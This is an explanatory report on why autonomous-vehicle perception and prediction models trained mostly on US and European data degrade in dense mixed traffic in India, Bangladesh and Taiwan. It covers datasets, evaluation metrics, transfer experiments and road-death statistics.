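# How autonomous vehicles and robots fail when moved from orderly to dense, mixed traffic

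## How driving systems work and how traffic differs between cities

A driving system is the set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver or alongside one. Engineers have built such systems for private cars, taxis, delivery vans and robots that carry parcels along pavements. Developers train most of them on recordings of traffic, and most of the recordings open to outside researchers come from orderly traffic, in which most vehicles keep to marked lanes and follow posted rules. Many cities instead have mixed traffic, in which trucks, cars, auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), scooters, carts and pedestrians share the same space with little lane separation. These road users often settle who goes first by informal norms, which are shared local practices that are absent from the traffic code or depart from it, such as edging forward to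 claim a gap. The difference between orderly and mixed traffic is a matter of degree, and one city can have both an orderly expressway and a market street with no discernible lanes.

### One turn across a stream of scooters

In the traditional design, a car waiting at a junction to turn across a stream of oncoming scooters handles the task in four steps.

The software first performs recognition, which converts readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects many times a second, each with a type, position and speed. In this scene the list might include forty scooters, a few half hidden behind a bus. Prediction then gives each object several possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. For example, a scooter will probably carry straight on, but it may swerve behind the car or stop. The planning step selects a path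 and speed that keep the car clear of the likely paths of others, follow the rules and still make progress. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Suppose a car needs four seconds to turn across a stream of scooters travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. Each scooter covers about 33 metres in that time, so a planner that enters only when its path will stay clear needs a gap of about that length. In dense traffic, such a gap may not appear for many minutes. A local driver creeps forward until the riders steer around the front of the car. Software can copy this only if it predicts how riders will respond to the car, as well as where they would go if the car stayed put.

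Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. If recognition misses a scooter, prediction doesn't forecast its path, and the planner treats the space the scooter is about to enter as free. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) identifies this build-up of error as a weakness of the traditional modular design. It also says that modular systems struggle to find the best result for the driving task as a whole in highly interactive mixed traffic.

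In an end-to-end model, developers merge the driving steps by training one network, or several joined together, to turn sensor input directly into driving actions. ALVINN and later NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steered with a single network, but according to Xu and colleagues this early approach coped poorly with rare situations and new surroundings. Newer designs such as UniAD keep separate stages for perception, prediction and planning inside the network but train them against a shared objective, so a recognition error that would spoil a turn is penalized more in training than one that would not. Merging the steps removes the hand-offs between modules, but the network still has to detect a scooter, predict its path and choose when to go. It can fail at any of these, and an engineer may find it harder to tell which. The range of situations in the training recordings also limits what the model can learn.

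### Levels, domains and shift

The consequences of a failure in the scooter scene depend on whether a human or the system is in charge. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. At Level 2, which covers the driver assistance now common in new cars, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise and remains responsible. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs no supervision within stated conditions. If the system misjudges a gap at Level 2, an alert driver can brake, but at Level 4 the same error could cause a collision because no human is ready to correct it.

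Engineers call those stated conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, traffic, weather and speeds in which a system is designed to work. An operator might confine its taxis to certain streets, to speeds below 70 kilometres an hour and to dry weather. Such conditions are easy to write down and check, but traffic is much harder to specify. The description "divided road, six lanes, daylight, dry" fits an arterial road in Chennai as well as one in Dallas, and a domain defined only in those terms omits most of the differences between the two.

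Statisticians would describe the move from Dallas to Chennai as a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The simplest way of training a driving model, which researchers call behaviour cloning, makes the problem easy to see. The developer collects N recorded situations s_i, each with the action a_i that a human driver took, and adjusts the model π to make the average error as small as possible:

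L = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(s_i), a_i)

Here ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the model's action and the driver's, and L is the average penalty over recorded situations only. If the data contains no dense mass of scooters, the formula does not constrain the model's output when one appears, and a very low L is no evidence of whether that output will be good or bad.

Some shifts involve inputs missing from the training data, such as a cart or a goods tricycle. Others are harder to spot because the scene looks familiar but the right response has changed. For example, a scooter edging into a junction may be about to stop in one city and about to go in another. Adding more recordings from the original city cannot correct this, because they only show how scooters behave there.

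A system's own driving can also cause a shift. Xu and colleagues describe how a model that copies expert drivers makes a small error and ends up in a position the experts were never in. It has no example to follow there, so it makes further errors. This can happen on an empty motorway, but dense traffic probably makes it worse because half a metre of drift is enough to change what nearby riders do next.

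### What "chaotic" can mean

Visitors often call mixed traffic chaotic, a word that covers several properties researchers can measure separately: density, the mix of road users, sideways movement and departure from posted rules.

Traffic density on a motorway is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. Without lanes, density has to be measured per unit of area. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of drone recordings from six busy sites in Taiwan, divides the number of road users present within an eight-second window by the area of the scene.

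The same team measures the traffic mix by the share of vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and two-wheeler riders, who have no vehicle body to protect them. ("Two-wheeler" here means a motorcycle, scooter or moped; Chen and colleagues also count tricycles as vulnerable.) This share doesn't measure variety, so for some purposes the team adds Shannon diversity, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the proportion of each type. A road with 95 cars and 5 trucks in every hundred vehicles scores about 0.20. The Chennai road described below, with its two-wheelers, cars and auto-rickshaws, scores about 0.82. A road with only scooters would score zero. The team also counts close encounters between road users of different types, defined as those with a time to collision under two seconds. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion.

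Classical traffic theory leaves out sideways movement. In *Beyond Lanes*, Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues (2026) used a group of drones to record the position of every vehicle 25 times a second along 550 metres of a nominally six-lane road in Chennai at peak hours. Two-wheelers made up 70.8% of the traffic, cars 20.4% and auto-rickshaws 7.3%. Drivers adjusted their position to neighbours on all sides, not just to the vehicle in front. *Beyond Lanes* concluded that a one-dimensional description could not represent this traffic, and treated flow as a vector with a forward and a sideways part.

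Departure from posted rules is the hardest of the four to assess. A researcher with a map and signal records can count riders who cross on red or travel against the flow, but cannot tell from the count alone whether they are being reckless or following a local practice that everyone at the junction expects. The distinction matters for a driving system because people can plan around a practice they expect.

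There is plenty of order in this traffic. In Chennai, Agrawal and colleagues found stop-and-go waves, which are bands of congestion that move backwards through a queue. Their dynamics were similar to those on roads with lane discipline, where earlier studies put the waves' speed at roughly 12 to 20 kilometres an hour. Earlier Indian studies reviewed in the same paper found that gaps vary systematically with the type of vehicle, with two-wheelers and auto-rickshaws keeping smaller and more variable gaps than cars and heavy vehicles. In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues recorded manoeuvres including hook turns (a turn across traffic in two stages, with a wait at the far corner), lane splitting and informal negotiation over right of way. A model could in principle learn these patterns, but perhaps not from data gathered elsewhere.

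Traffic patterns also vary within a country. *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (Ali, 2025) presents drone recordings from six stretches of road in the Delhi region, which span a range of vehicle mixes and densities. The recordings also show lane-keeping preferences, so lanes have some influence even there. Crash records differ between cities too. According to OpenCity's *Indian Roads Continue to be Deadly with Pedestrians Paying the Price*, speeding accounted for 87.2% of road deaths in Bengaluru in 2024 but 39.1% in Delhi, where "dangerous driving" accounted for 59.4%. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how the two police forces record the causes of crashes. Even so, Bengaluru's figures would be a poor guide to Delhi's, and a developer who tested in one city would have reason to test again in the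 other.

### Where the public training data come from

The dominant public datasets come mainly from a handful of US and European cities and Singapore, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* ("mixed" here means automated and human-driven vehicles on the same road). They warn that models trained on US highway data may behave implausibly in the dense traffic of South and Southeast Asian cities. The table below shows the locations they list beside the shares of vulnerable road users that Chen and colleagues calculated.

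| Dataset | Location | Vulnerable road users, share of all road users |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 10.0% |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 11.5% |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 20.1% |
| inD | Four junctions in Germany | 39.4% |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 46.3% |
| HetroD | Six sites in Taiwan | 69.9% |

The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is real but should be read with care. HetroD and inD come from drones that hover over chosen spots and record almost everyone, while the other four come from sensors on moving cars, which lose sight of people behind other vehicles. The German junctions are not known for disorder, yet they reach 39.4% and are nearly as dense as the Taiwanese sites (0.023 against 0.026 on Chen and colleagues' measure). A dataset with a low share can also still contain many close encounters between different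 types of road user. On the same team's scale for such encounters, Waymo's data rank first, at 1.000, with HetroD at 0.889. The American data most clearly lack a junction where scooters outnumber cars and determine how a car gets through.

Some public driving data comes from Asia, including the Singapore portions of nuScenes and nuPlan, the Indian Driving Dataset of street images, and drone recordings from Chennai, Delhi and Taiwan. The drone datasets are small. HetroD, for example, has 17.5 hours of recordings, compared with more than 570 in Waymo's dataset. Agrawal and colleagues also note that most earlier recordings of lane-free traffic show free-flowing to moderately congested roads, with little of the sustained congestion in which vehicles interact most.

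PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, a large dataset that NVIDIA released in October 2025, includes no driving from Asia, Africa or Latin America, although Xu and colleagues list its source as "Global". NVIDIA counts 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries. Half of the clips come from the United States and the rest from 24 members of the European Union.

However, companies train on far more data than open datasets contain, and they publish little of it. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) reports 80,000 hours of training video for the company's driving model Alpamayo, about 46 times the length of the open sensor dataset, but gives no breakdown by country alongside that figure. The geography of public data therefore shows what independent researchers can test, but it is weaker evidence of what any particular company's vehicles have encountered.

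### Who dies on Indian roads

India has some of the best-documented mixed traffic. Road crashes killed 183,382 people there in 2025, 3.5% more than the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Road crash deaths rose by 3.5% to 183,382 in 2025* (2026). The death toll comes from police reports, which recorded 513,563 crashes, according to a parliamentary reply by the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, in The Pioneer's *Fatalities on National Highways decline for first time since pandemic* (2026).

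The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Road Accidents in India 2024*, the latest official source to break down road deaths by type of road user, records 177,175 deaths that year. Two-wheeler riders accounted for 46.2% of them, pedestrians for 20.6%, and people in cars, taxis and vans for only 12.4%. The National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps a separate count, puts two-wheeler riders at 48.3% and pedestrians at 14.7%, according to Deccan Herald. That is about 25,800 pedestrian deaths, compared with about 36,500 in the ministry's count. The pedestrian share is therefore less certain than the two-wheeler share, which is similar enough in both counts to use.

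According to the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways, 70.8% of these deaths happen in rural areas and only 9.7% in the 50 cities with more than a million people. In those cities, two-wheeler riders, cyclists and pedestrians, who have no vehicle body around them, made up 74% of the dead in 2023, up from 59% in 2019, according to The News Minute's *Why 9 Bike Riders Die Every Hour*. National highways, about 2% of the road network, accounted for 36.6% of all deaths in 2024. A driverless taxi service confined to the centre of Bengaluru would therefore hardly change the national total, whatever its safety record. Driver assistance in private cars, which owners drive on highways, could raise or lower it.

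## Recognising roads, vehicles and hazards

Recognition is the first step in turning sensor data into steering, and driving research uses two main methods for it. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or bus. Object detection draws a box around each object and labels its class. Segmentation suits surfaces such as tarmac and mud, which don't divide into countable objects. When many scooters approach at once, a planner needs to tell them apart, which detection makes possible.

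### How researchers score recognition

Scores for both tasks start from intersection over union (IoU). It compares the area a model marks as, say, a scooter with the area a human annotator marked:

IoU = area the two share / area the two cover together

Suppose the scooter fills 100 pixels and the model labels 90 pixels as scooter, 60 of them correctly. The two areas share 60 pixels and together cover 100 + 90 − 60 = 130, so the IoU is 60/130, or about 0.46. For segmentation, researchers calculate each class's IoU over all test images, then average these to get the mean IoU (mIoU), usually given as a percentage. Each class has equal weight, so a poor result on bicycles lowers the mean as much as a poor result on road, which fills far more of the picture.

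In detection, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a street holds ten scooters and the model draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. The model also attaches a confidence to each box. Discarding the doubtful boxes usually raises precision and lowers recall, so researchers vary the cut-off and report average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

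AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision averaged over classes. mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the stricter mAP50:95 averages the results for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

### The Indian Driving Dataset

Much segmentation research has relied on Cityscapes, a set of street images from 50 European cities in daylight and mostly good weather. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) presented a counterpart from mixed traffic, the Indian Driving Dataset. They recorded 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad and selected 10,004 images, taking more from junctions and other crowded places. Annotators outlined the contents of each image using 34 classes, including several that Cityscapes lacks, such as auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards. They first trained on Cityscapes images until their labels matched the originals with more than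 95% accuracy. A later version has 20,000 images, according to *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Collaborative Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2021).

Even careful annotators could not always agree on what counts as a caravan or a trailer, for example. The team therefore arranged the labels in four levels of 7, 16, 26 and 30, from broadest to narrowest. Each broader label merges the narrower ones that people are most likely to confuse. A network trained on the Indian images scored 85.9 mIoU with 7 labels, 72.6 with 16 and 66.6 with 26, so much of its error came from confusing similar classes.

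Flat ground has three labels. "Road" is ground that is safe to drive on, "drivable fallback" is ground a car could cross but not safely, such as a muddy verge, and "non-drivable fallback" is ground a car cannot cross. "Drivable fallback" was less necessary in European datasets because a kerb or barrier usually marks the edge of the road.

Varma and colleagues trained the same network, DRN-D-38, separately on Cityscapes and on the Indian images to measure how well recognition transfers. They tested each version on both datasets, counting only 16 shared classes. The table gives the IoU, in percent, for some of those classes.

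| Class | Cityscapes model on Cityscapes | Cityscapes model on Indian roads | Indian model on Indian roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 72 | 92 |
| Person | 81 | 30 | 73 |
| Motorcycle | 60 | 47 | 80 |
| Bicycle | 76 | 10 | 42 |
| Car | 94 | 58 | 89 |
| Bus | 78 | 19 | 78 |
| Traffic light | 67 | 8 | 38 |
| Mean of all 16 | 76 | 34 | 70 |

The last two columns use the same Indian images, so the 36-point gap between them comes from what each model had learned, not the difficulty of the streets. Indian roads were only slightly harder for a model trained on them than Cityscapes was for a model trained on Cityscapes. The move from Europe also lowered scores for vehicles that visitors to India would find familiar, with buses losing 59 points compared with 13 for motorcycles.

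In the other direction, the Indian model scored 49 on Cityscapes, a fall of 21 points, compared with a fall of 42 for the European model. The variety of Indian scenes may have prepared it better for a new place, but its dataset was also about twice as large, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It still did badly on some classes that it recognised well at home, scoring 34 on European motorcycles and 17 on European buses, so training in mixed traffic did not replace local data either. The team found a similar imbalance with BDD100K, an American set of dashboard images. The model trained on American images scored 32 on Indian ones, while the Indian model scored 44 on American ones.

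### Missing classes, unfamiliar appearance and unclear edges

Missing classes cause errors because a model with no label for an auto-rickshaw has to call it a car, a truck or part of the background. This can explain little of the fall from 76 to 34 in the 2018 experiment, which scored only shared classes, but it matters on the road. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, did not recognise three-wheelers at all in Indian traffic. Training on new examples helps considerably. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of where motorcyclists look, added an auto-rickshaw class to a COCO-trained detector and reached 92.7% precision and 75.9% recall, which means the detector still missed about one auto-rickshaw in four.

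The gap can close with more data. *DriveIndia* (Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi, 2025) describes a dataset of 66,986 images with 24 object classes, collected over more than 3,400 kilometres of roads in southern India in conditions including fog and rain. The best detector tested, YOLOv8, reached an mAP50 of 78.7%. The paper gives two different values for the stricter mAP50:95, 51.7% and 56.4%. Auto-rickshaws had an mAP50 of 94.0%, nearly level with cars at 94.5% and motorcycles at 94.7%. Pedestrians scored 75.4% and pushcarts 39.1%, although the validation images contained only 29 pushcarts, too few for a firm estimate.

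Some classes scored poorly for reasons other than rarity. Potholes scored 49.7% and route boards 84.1%, though both appeared about equally often in the validation images (358 and 333 times). Potholes lack the standard shape and clear edges of route boards. Unmarked speed bumps lack them too and are also rare, and they scored 45.4%. DriveIndia has few or no night scenes, so these figures are for daylight.

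Even objects from classes in a model's training data can be hard to recognise when they look unfamiliar. Varma and colleagues mention worn vehicles, motorcycles with several riders, heavy shadows, dust and smog. *IDD-AW* (2023) extended the Indian data to bad weather. It contains 5,000 pairs of colour and near-infrared images, with 1,500 pairs in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in low light and 1,000 in snow, according to the *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024). The researchers trained one strong network, InternImage, on different datasets and tested it on these images. It scored below 45 mIoU when trained on Cityscapes and 46.6 when trained on ACDC, a European set of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Training on the original Indian data, which has little of that weather, raised the score to 53.4. Training data from the same place therefore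 helped more than data from similar weather, though training on IDD-AW itself worked best, at 64.5. In snow, the model trained on the original Indian data scored only 32.

Some of the apparent difference between countries comes from differences in camera viewpoint. *BMD-45* (2026) compared dashboard images from the Indian Driving Dataset with images from fixed traffic cameras in developing cities, using only vehicle classes that both contain. On the fixed-camera images, a detector called D-FINE scored an mAP50:95 of 0.823 when trained on such images, but 0.468 when trained on dashboard images. The loss was similar on the dashboard images, where the score fell from 0.444 to 0.261 when the detector was trained on fixed-camera images instead. Any comparison between two datasets, including the one from 2018, may therefore mix the effects of unfamiliar traffic and an unfamiliar viewpoint.

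Unclear road edges are the third problem. Cityscapes models often labelled flat ground beside Indian roads as road, whether or not it was safe to drive on. Even the model trained on Indian data confused drivable ground, non-drivable ground and vegetation. Lidar measures shape directly, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. *BhopalMLS* (2026) fine-tuned two lidar foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted) on scans of mixed Indian streets. Both scored about 71 mIoU overall, with 86 to 87 for "road" but only 25 to 26 for "ground". More training images may not be enough, because whether a verge is drivable depends partly on how soft it is, which a picture may not show.

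### How newer models transfer

DRN-D-38 is now an old model. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of Cityscapes-trained models on Indian images, using a range of older and newer networks. The newer networks lost clearly less accuracy, and their advantage grew as the test images became less like Cityscapes.

The models' calibration did not improve in the same way. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the pixels to which it gives 90% confidence. Between Cityscapes and ACDC, the larger of the two shifts in the study, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the older ones, but calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. On Indian images, too, calibration error remained well above its Cityscapes level after a standard correction. A planner can slow the vehicle when recognition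 is uncertain, but only if the recognition software reports low confidence. Calibration improved considerably when the team could use sample images from the test locations.

Foundation models have raised accuracy further. In *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from a video game, adapted them to Cityscapes, and tested them on a third dataset that the networks had not seen. A large network scored 54.6 on this dataset when it was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and 65.5 when it started from the foundation model DINOv2. *AD-SAM* (2025) adapted another foundation model, Segment Anything, to Cityscapes and found that it kept about 85% of its score when tested on BDD100K. Moving from European to American streets is a smaller change than moving to Hyderabad, and the paper lists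 tests in more regions as future work.

Open-vocabulary models address missing classes by accepting class names as text, so a developer can type "auto-rickshaw" without labelling any examples. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tested existing open-vocabulary methods trained on only seven Cityscapes classes. On other datasets with 19 classes, the best method averaged 50.7 mIoU. Typing a class name evidently gives partial results, but they are far less accurate than those that local labels gave even in 2018.

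Vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions in words, do well on some Indian scenes. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street images from six countries, with the Indian images taken from the Indian Driving Dataset. Without any hint about the country, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 90.2% of the Indian perception questions correctly and InternVL3-8B answered 87.3%. Their Japanese scores were 16.4% and 17.6%, but rose to 82.4% and 95.8% when the researchers supplied the relevant traffic rule. The models had apparently detected the Japanese stop sign, an inverted triangle, without connecting it to a duty to stop. In a sample of InternVL3-8B's errors on Indian images, Ma and colleagues attributed 77% to missing knowledge of local rules and a minority to misreading the image.

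Multiple-choice scores somewhat overstate how well the models understand images. InternVL3-8B still answered 48.5% of all the questions correctly when the researchers removed the image. Open questions about crowded Indian streets are also harder. *RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh S, 2026) used almost 9,000 images from Coimbatore, Kochi and the highway between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.8% of the counting questions correctly and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5 answered 66.7%, though some of these questions needed only a yes or no. A model can detect scooters in a street but miscount them. GPT-4o and Phi-3.5 both date from 2024, and current models may do better.

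### Lidar on all sides

In lane traffic, the most urgent hazards tend to be ahead, but in mixed traffic a scooter may pass on either side or cut in from behind. Many older lidar datasets cover only the view ahead. IDD-3D, a 2023 extension of the Indian Driving Dataset, added several cameras and lidar so that researchers could locate and track objects in three dimensions. In *Eyes All Around*, Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari (2026) studied detection in all directions. They labelled 5,200 lidar frames from dense Indian city traffic and split each scan into three overlapping sectors, so that an object on the boundary of one would appear whole in another. They also used a network whose internal representation rotates predictably with the scene, so that it could recognise a bus in any direction around the vehicle.

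Average precision in three dimensions was 90.5% for cars, 76.3% for buses, 74.2% for trucks, 69.5% for cyclists, 68.1% for motorcyclists and 61.0% for pedestrians. The three lowest scores were for the road users with the least protection. Darshan and colleagues attribute the low pedestrian score to sparse lidar points, frequent occlusion and varied appearance.

Their scoring rule probably contributes as well, because it required an IoU of 0.7 for every class, which is harsher on small objects. If a box is 15 centimetres too far to one side and otherwise perfect, a car 1.8 metres wide has an IoU of 1.65/1.95, or 0.85, and passes. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide has an IoU of 0.45/0.75, or 0.60, and counts as a miss, although the error would hardly affect a planner.

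The study is also limited by its data, which is private and was recorded in daytime and mostly fair weather. The team did not test any competing detector on this data or separately measure how much the rotation design contributed. Auto-rickshaws appear in the recordings but are not among the six labelled classes, so the published scores do not show how well the system detects one of the most common vehicles around it.

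### Hazards that have not happened yet

Drivers in Dhaka slow down for a stationary bus because a passenger may step out from behind it. That passenger is a latent hazard, meaning a danger that is not yet visible or immediate. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models make this kind of judgement. They chose 500 Bangladeshi road images for variety, 375 from one existing dataset and 125 from another. Four undergraduates labelled each image with the main hazard (from eleven types, or none), its timing, its severity and the right defensive actions.

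Three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6, then filled in the same form without training on the task. Their instructions described the scenes as mixed traffic in Bangladesh and told them not to invent lane markings, signals or zebra crossings.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hazard correct | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
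| Timing correct | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Severity correct | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% |
| High-severity cases recognised | 5.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Overlap of recommended actions | 22.0% | 25.8% | 29.9% |

All three models were 88% to 89% accurate at detecting whether an image contained a hazard, but 89% of the images did, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done as well. The annotators chose rickshaws or easybikes (battery-powered three-wheelers) as the main hazard in 41% of images, so always giving that answer would identify the hazard type more accurately than any of the models did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that answer for 85% of images. Always answering "latent" to the timing question would score 80.8%.

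On timing, MiniCPM-V-4.6 labelled every risk as immediate, or as both immediate and latent, so a car that acted on its output would brake too often. InternVL3-8B recognised none of the 58 scenes that the annotators considered most serious, so a car relying on it might brake too little, even though its severity score was the best of the three.

Al Maruf and colleagues also marked 57% of images as containing a geographic trap, where a model might assume Western infrastructure, such as a pavement or formal lanes, that isn't there. When asked on the form whether such bias was possible, the models flagged at most 1.8% of the marked scenes. This figure measures how often the models flagged the risk, not how often they invented infrastructure. The instructions had already told them to avoid such inventions, so a "no" could even have been a report that the model had complied.

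The labels should be treated with some caution because only one person made the initial label for each image, the two reviewers also reviewed their own work, and a single frame cannot show whether a rickshaw is moving. Without a figure for agreement between people, it is unclear how far below 100% a careful human would score. On a different test with Japanese scenes, *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that humans scored 62.5% and the best of more than 25 models scored 57%. The failures on high-severity scenes are harder to attribute to labelling, but they come from three small models, two of them running at reduced numerical precision, and larger models might do much better.

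### When an error becomes a danger

Standard detection scores treat all misses alike. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, which costs as much recall as a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose to rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand while the miss lasts. For a stationary object at distance R, a car travelling at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

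a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, or 8.3 metres per second, with the team's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, can stop in time for a pushcart it recognises at 30 metres by braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. At 10 metres it needs about 4.6, and at 6 metres about 9.9, which is practically the limit of emergency braking on a dry road. A recognition error that would be harmless if it ended at 30 metres therefore becomes dangerous if it lasts another two or three seconds.

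For phantom objects, Kaul and colleagues instead add up the speed a car would lose by braking for them. In one scene from nuScenes, which was recorded in the United States and Singapore, a phantom about 20 metres ahead persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 kilometres an hour. In a scene from Argoverse 2, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking required never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared because both vehicles were slowing down.

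Across the two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the team chose for a critical error. That share would probably be lower in dense mixed traffic, where road users pass close to the car and leave less room to recover. Phantom detections are also more dangerous there, because a rider following closely may not be able to stop when the car brakes for an object that isn't there.

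The type of mistake matters too. If a detector labels an auto-rickshaw as a car but puts the box in the right place, the planner can still avoid hitting it. The wrong label becomes harmful if the prediction software then forecasts that the auto-rickshaw will keep to a lane, as a car might. Mistaking a soft verge for road has no effect until the car pulls over to let a bus past. IDD-AW's Safe mIoU partly accounts for such differences by designating important classes, such as living things and vehicles, and lowering the score when a model misclassifies them in dangerous ways.

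Other researchers have designed scores that reflect how perception errors affect planning. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risk from object errors with the risk from lane errors, and found safety-critical mistakes that ordinary scores did not reveal. The lane component would be of little use on a road without usable lanes, though. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats missed objects and overestimated distances as the unsafe errors, and excludes objects hidden behind others so that the score covers those that most affect the plan. Excluding hidden objects may be reasonable on an open road, but in the Bangladeshi scenes a vehicle often needs to slow down because of a person behind a bus.

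## Predicting how other road users will move

After recognition software locates the scooters around a car, prediction software forecasts their paths. It uses each road user's recent positions, usually from the last one to five seconds, along with the movements of its neighbours and a map. It outputs several weighted paths, often six, because a single forecast can mislead. For example, a rider coming up behind a stopped bus may pass it on the left or the right, and a forecast that averages those two paths would run into the back of the bus.

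### Typical endpoints and lane maps

MTR (Motion Transformer), a widely used forecaster, starts with 64 candidate endpoints each for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its developers grouped the endpoints of all the tracks in the training data into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a candidate (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*). The network then adjusts the candidates to fit the map and the surrounding traffic.

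MTR uses the same 64 points in every scene, so many of them fall in places a car could not reach. Demmler and colleagues took vehicle endpoints from the map instead. Their software matches a car to a lane, follows every lawful route for eight seconds at 15 miles per hour above the speed limit, and reduces the reachable points to 64. *ControlMTR* (2024) similarly spaces its candidates along the centrelines a vehicle may lawfully follow.

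On data from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, the map-based endpoints reduced the error by about 20 centimetres for vehicles that finished within a metre of a lawful route. This advantage faded between 1 and 1.5 metres, and the original endpoints did better beyond that. A blend of the two kept its advantage up to 3 metres. Large departures from the map were rare here, and Demmler and colleagues suggest that a separate module could handle illegal manoeuvres. That would suit orderly traffic, but where riders routinely filter between lanes or travel against the flow, the module would have to handle much of the traffic.

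### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often score a forecast by its final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the predicted endpoint and the real one. When a model outputs several paths, they use the one that ends closest to the truth and call its error minFDE. This ignores how likely the model considered that path. Brier-FDE, which Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, and *Foresight in Motion* (2025) both define, adds a penalty for low confidence:

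Brier-FDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here minFDE is in metres, p is the probability that the model gave to the closest path, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model gives a scooter a 60% chance of going straight, a 30% chance of swerving left and a 10% chance of stopping. The rider swerves and finishes 1.2 metres from the end of the predicted swerving path. The penalty is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, which is added to the 1.2-metre error to give a Brier-FDE of 1.69. If the model had given the swerve an 80% chance, the penalty would have been 0.04 and the score 1.24.

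Because the penalty can never exceed 1, the average score of 6.71 reported below means that even the best path missed by at least 5.7 metres on average. The measure is also lenient because it picks the best path in hindsight. A planner has to act before anyone knows which path is right, and one that relied on the 60% forecast would have left no room for the swerve. Scores also depend on speed, since a fast vehicle covers more ground and leaves more room for error. A low score on slow city traffic and a higher one on fast roads may reflect equally good forecasting.

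### Early work without lanes

*TraPHic* (Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2018) predicts how road users will move in mixed traffic without using lane information. For each road user, the network uses the neighbours within a surrounding ellipse and processes those in the half-ellipse ahead, called the horizon, separately. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so a motorcycle that cuts in front of a car can count for more than a pedestrian beside it. The inputs also include the crowding around each road user and the road user's size, because a bus cannot turn as sharply as a bicycle.

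The team tested the network on TRAF, a set of 50 videos from Asian cities with about 13 motor vehicles, 5 pedestrians and 2 bicycles in a typical frame. Given three seconds of movement, it predicted the next five with an average error of 0.78 metres along the path and 2.44 metres at the end. The best competing model, designed for motorways, had a final error of 8.01 metres with its default settings and 3.35 metres after training on TRAF. Retraining therefore reduced the older model's final error by 4.66 metres, more than the 0.91 metres that still separated it from the new network.

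Most of the design's benefit came from the horizon. The average error was 2.73 metres with neither the horizon nor the information about size and behaviour, 2.33 metres with only the size and behaviour information, and 1.22 metres with only the horizon. On recordings of American motorways, however, TraPHic did slightly worse than the best existing method. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to TraPHic being designed for dense, varied traffic.

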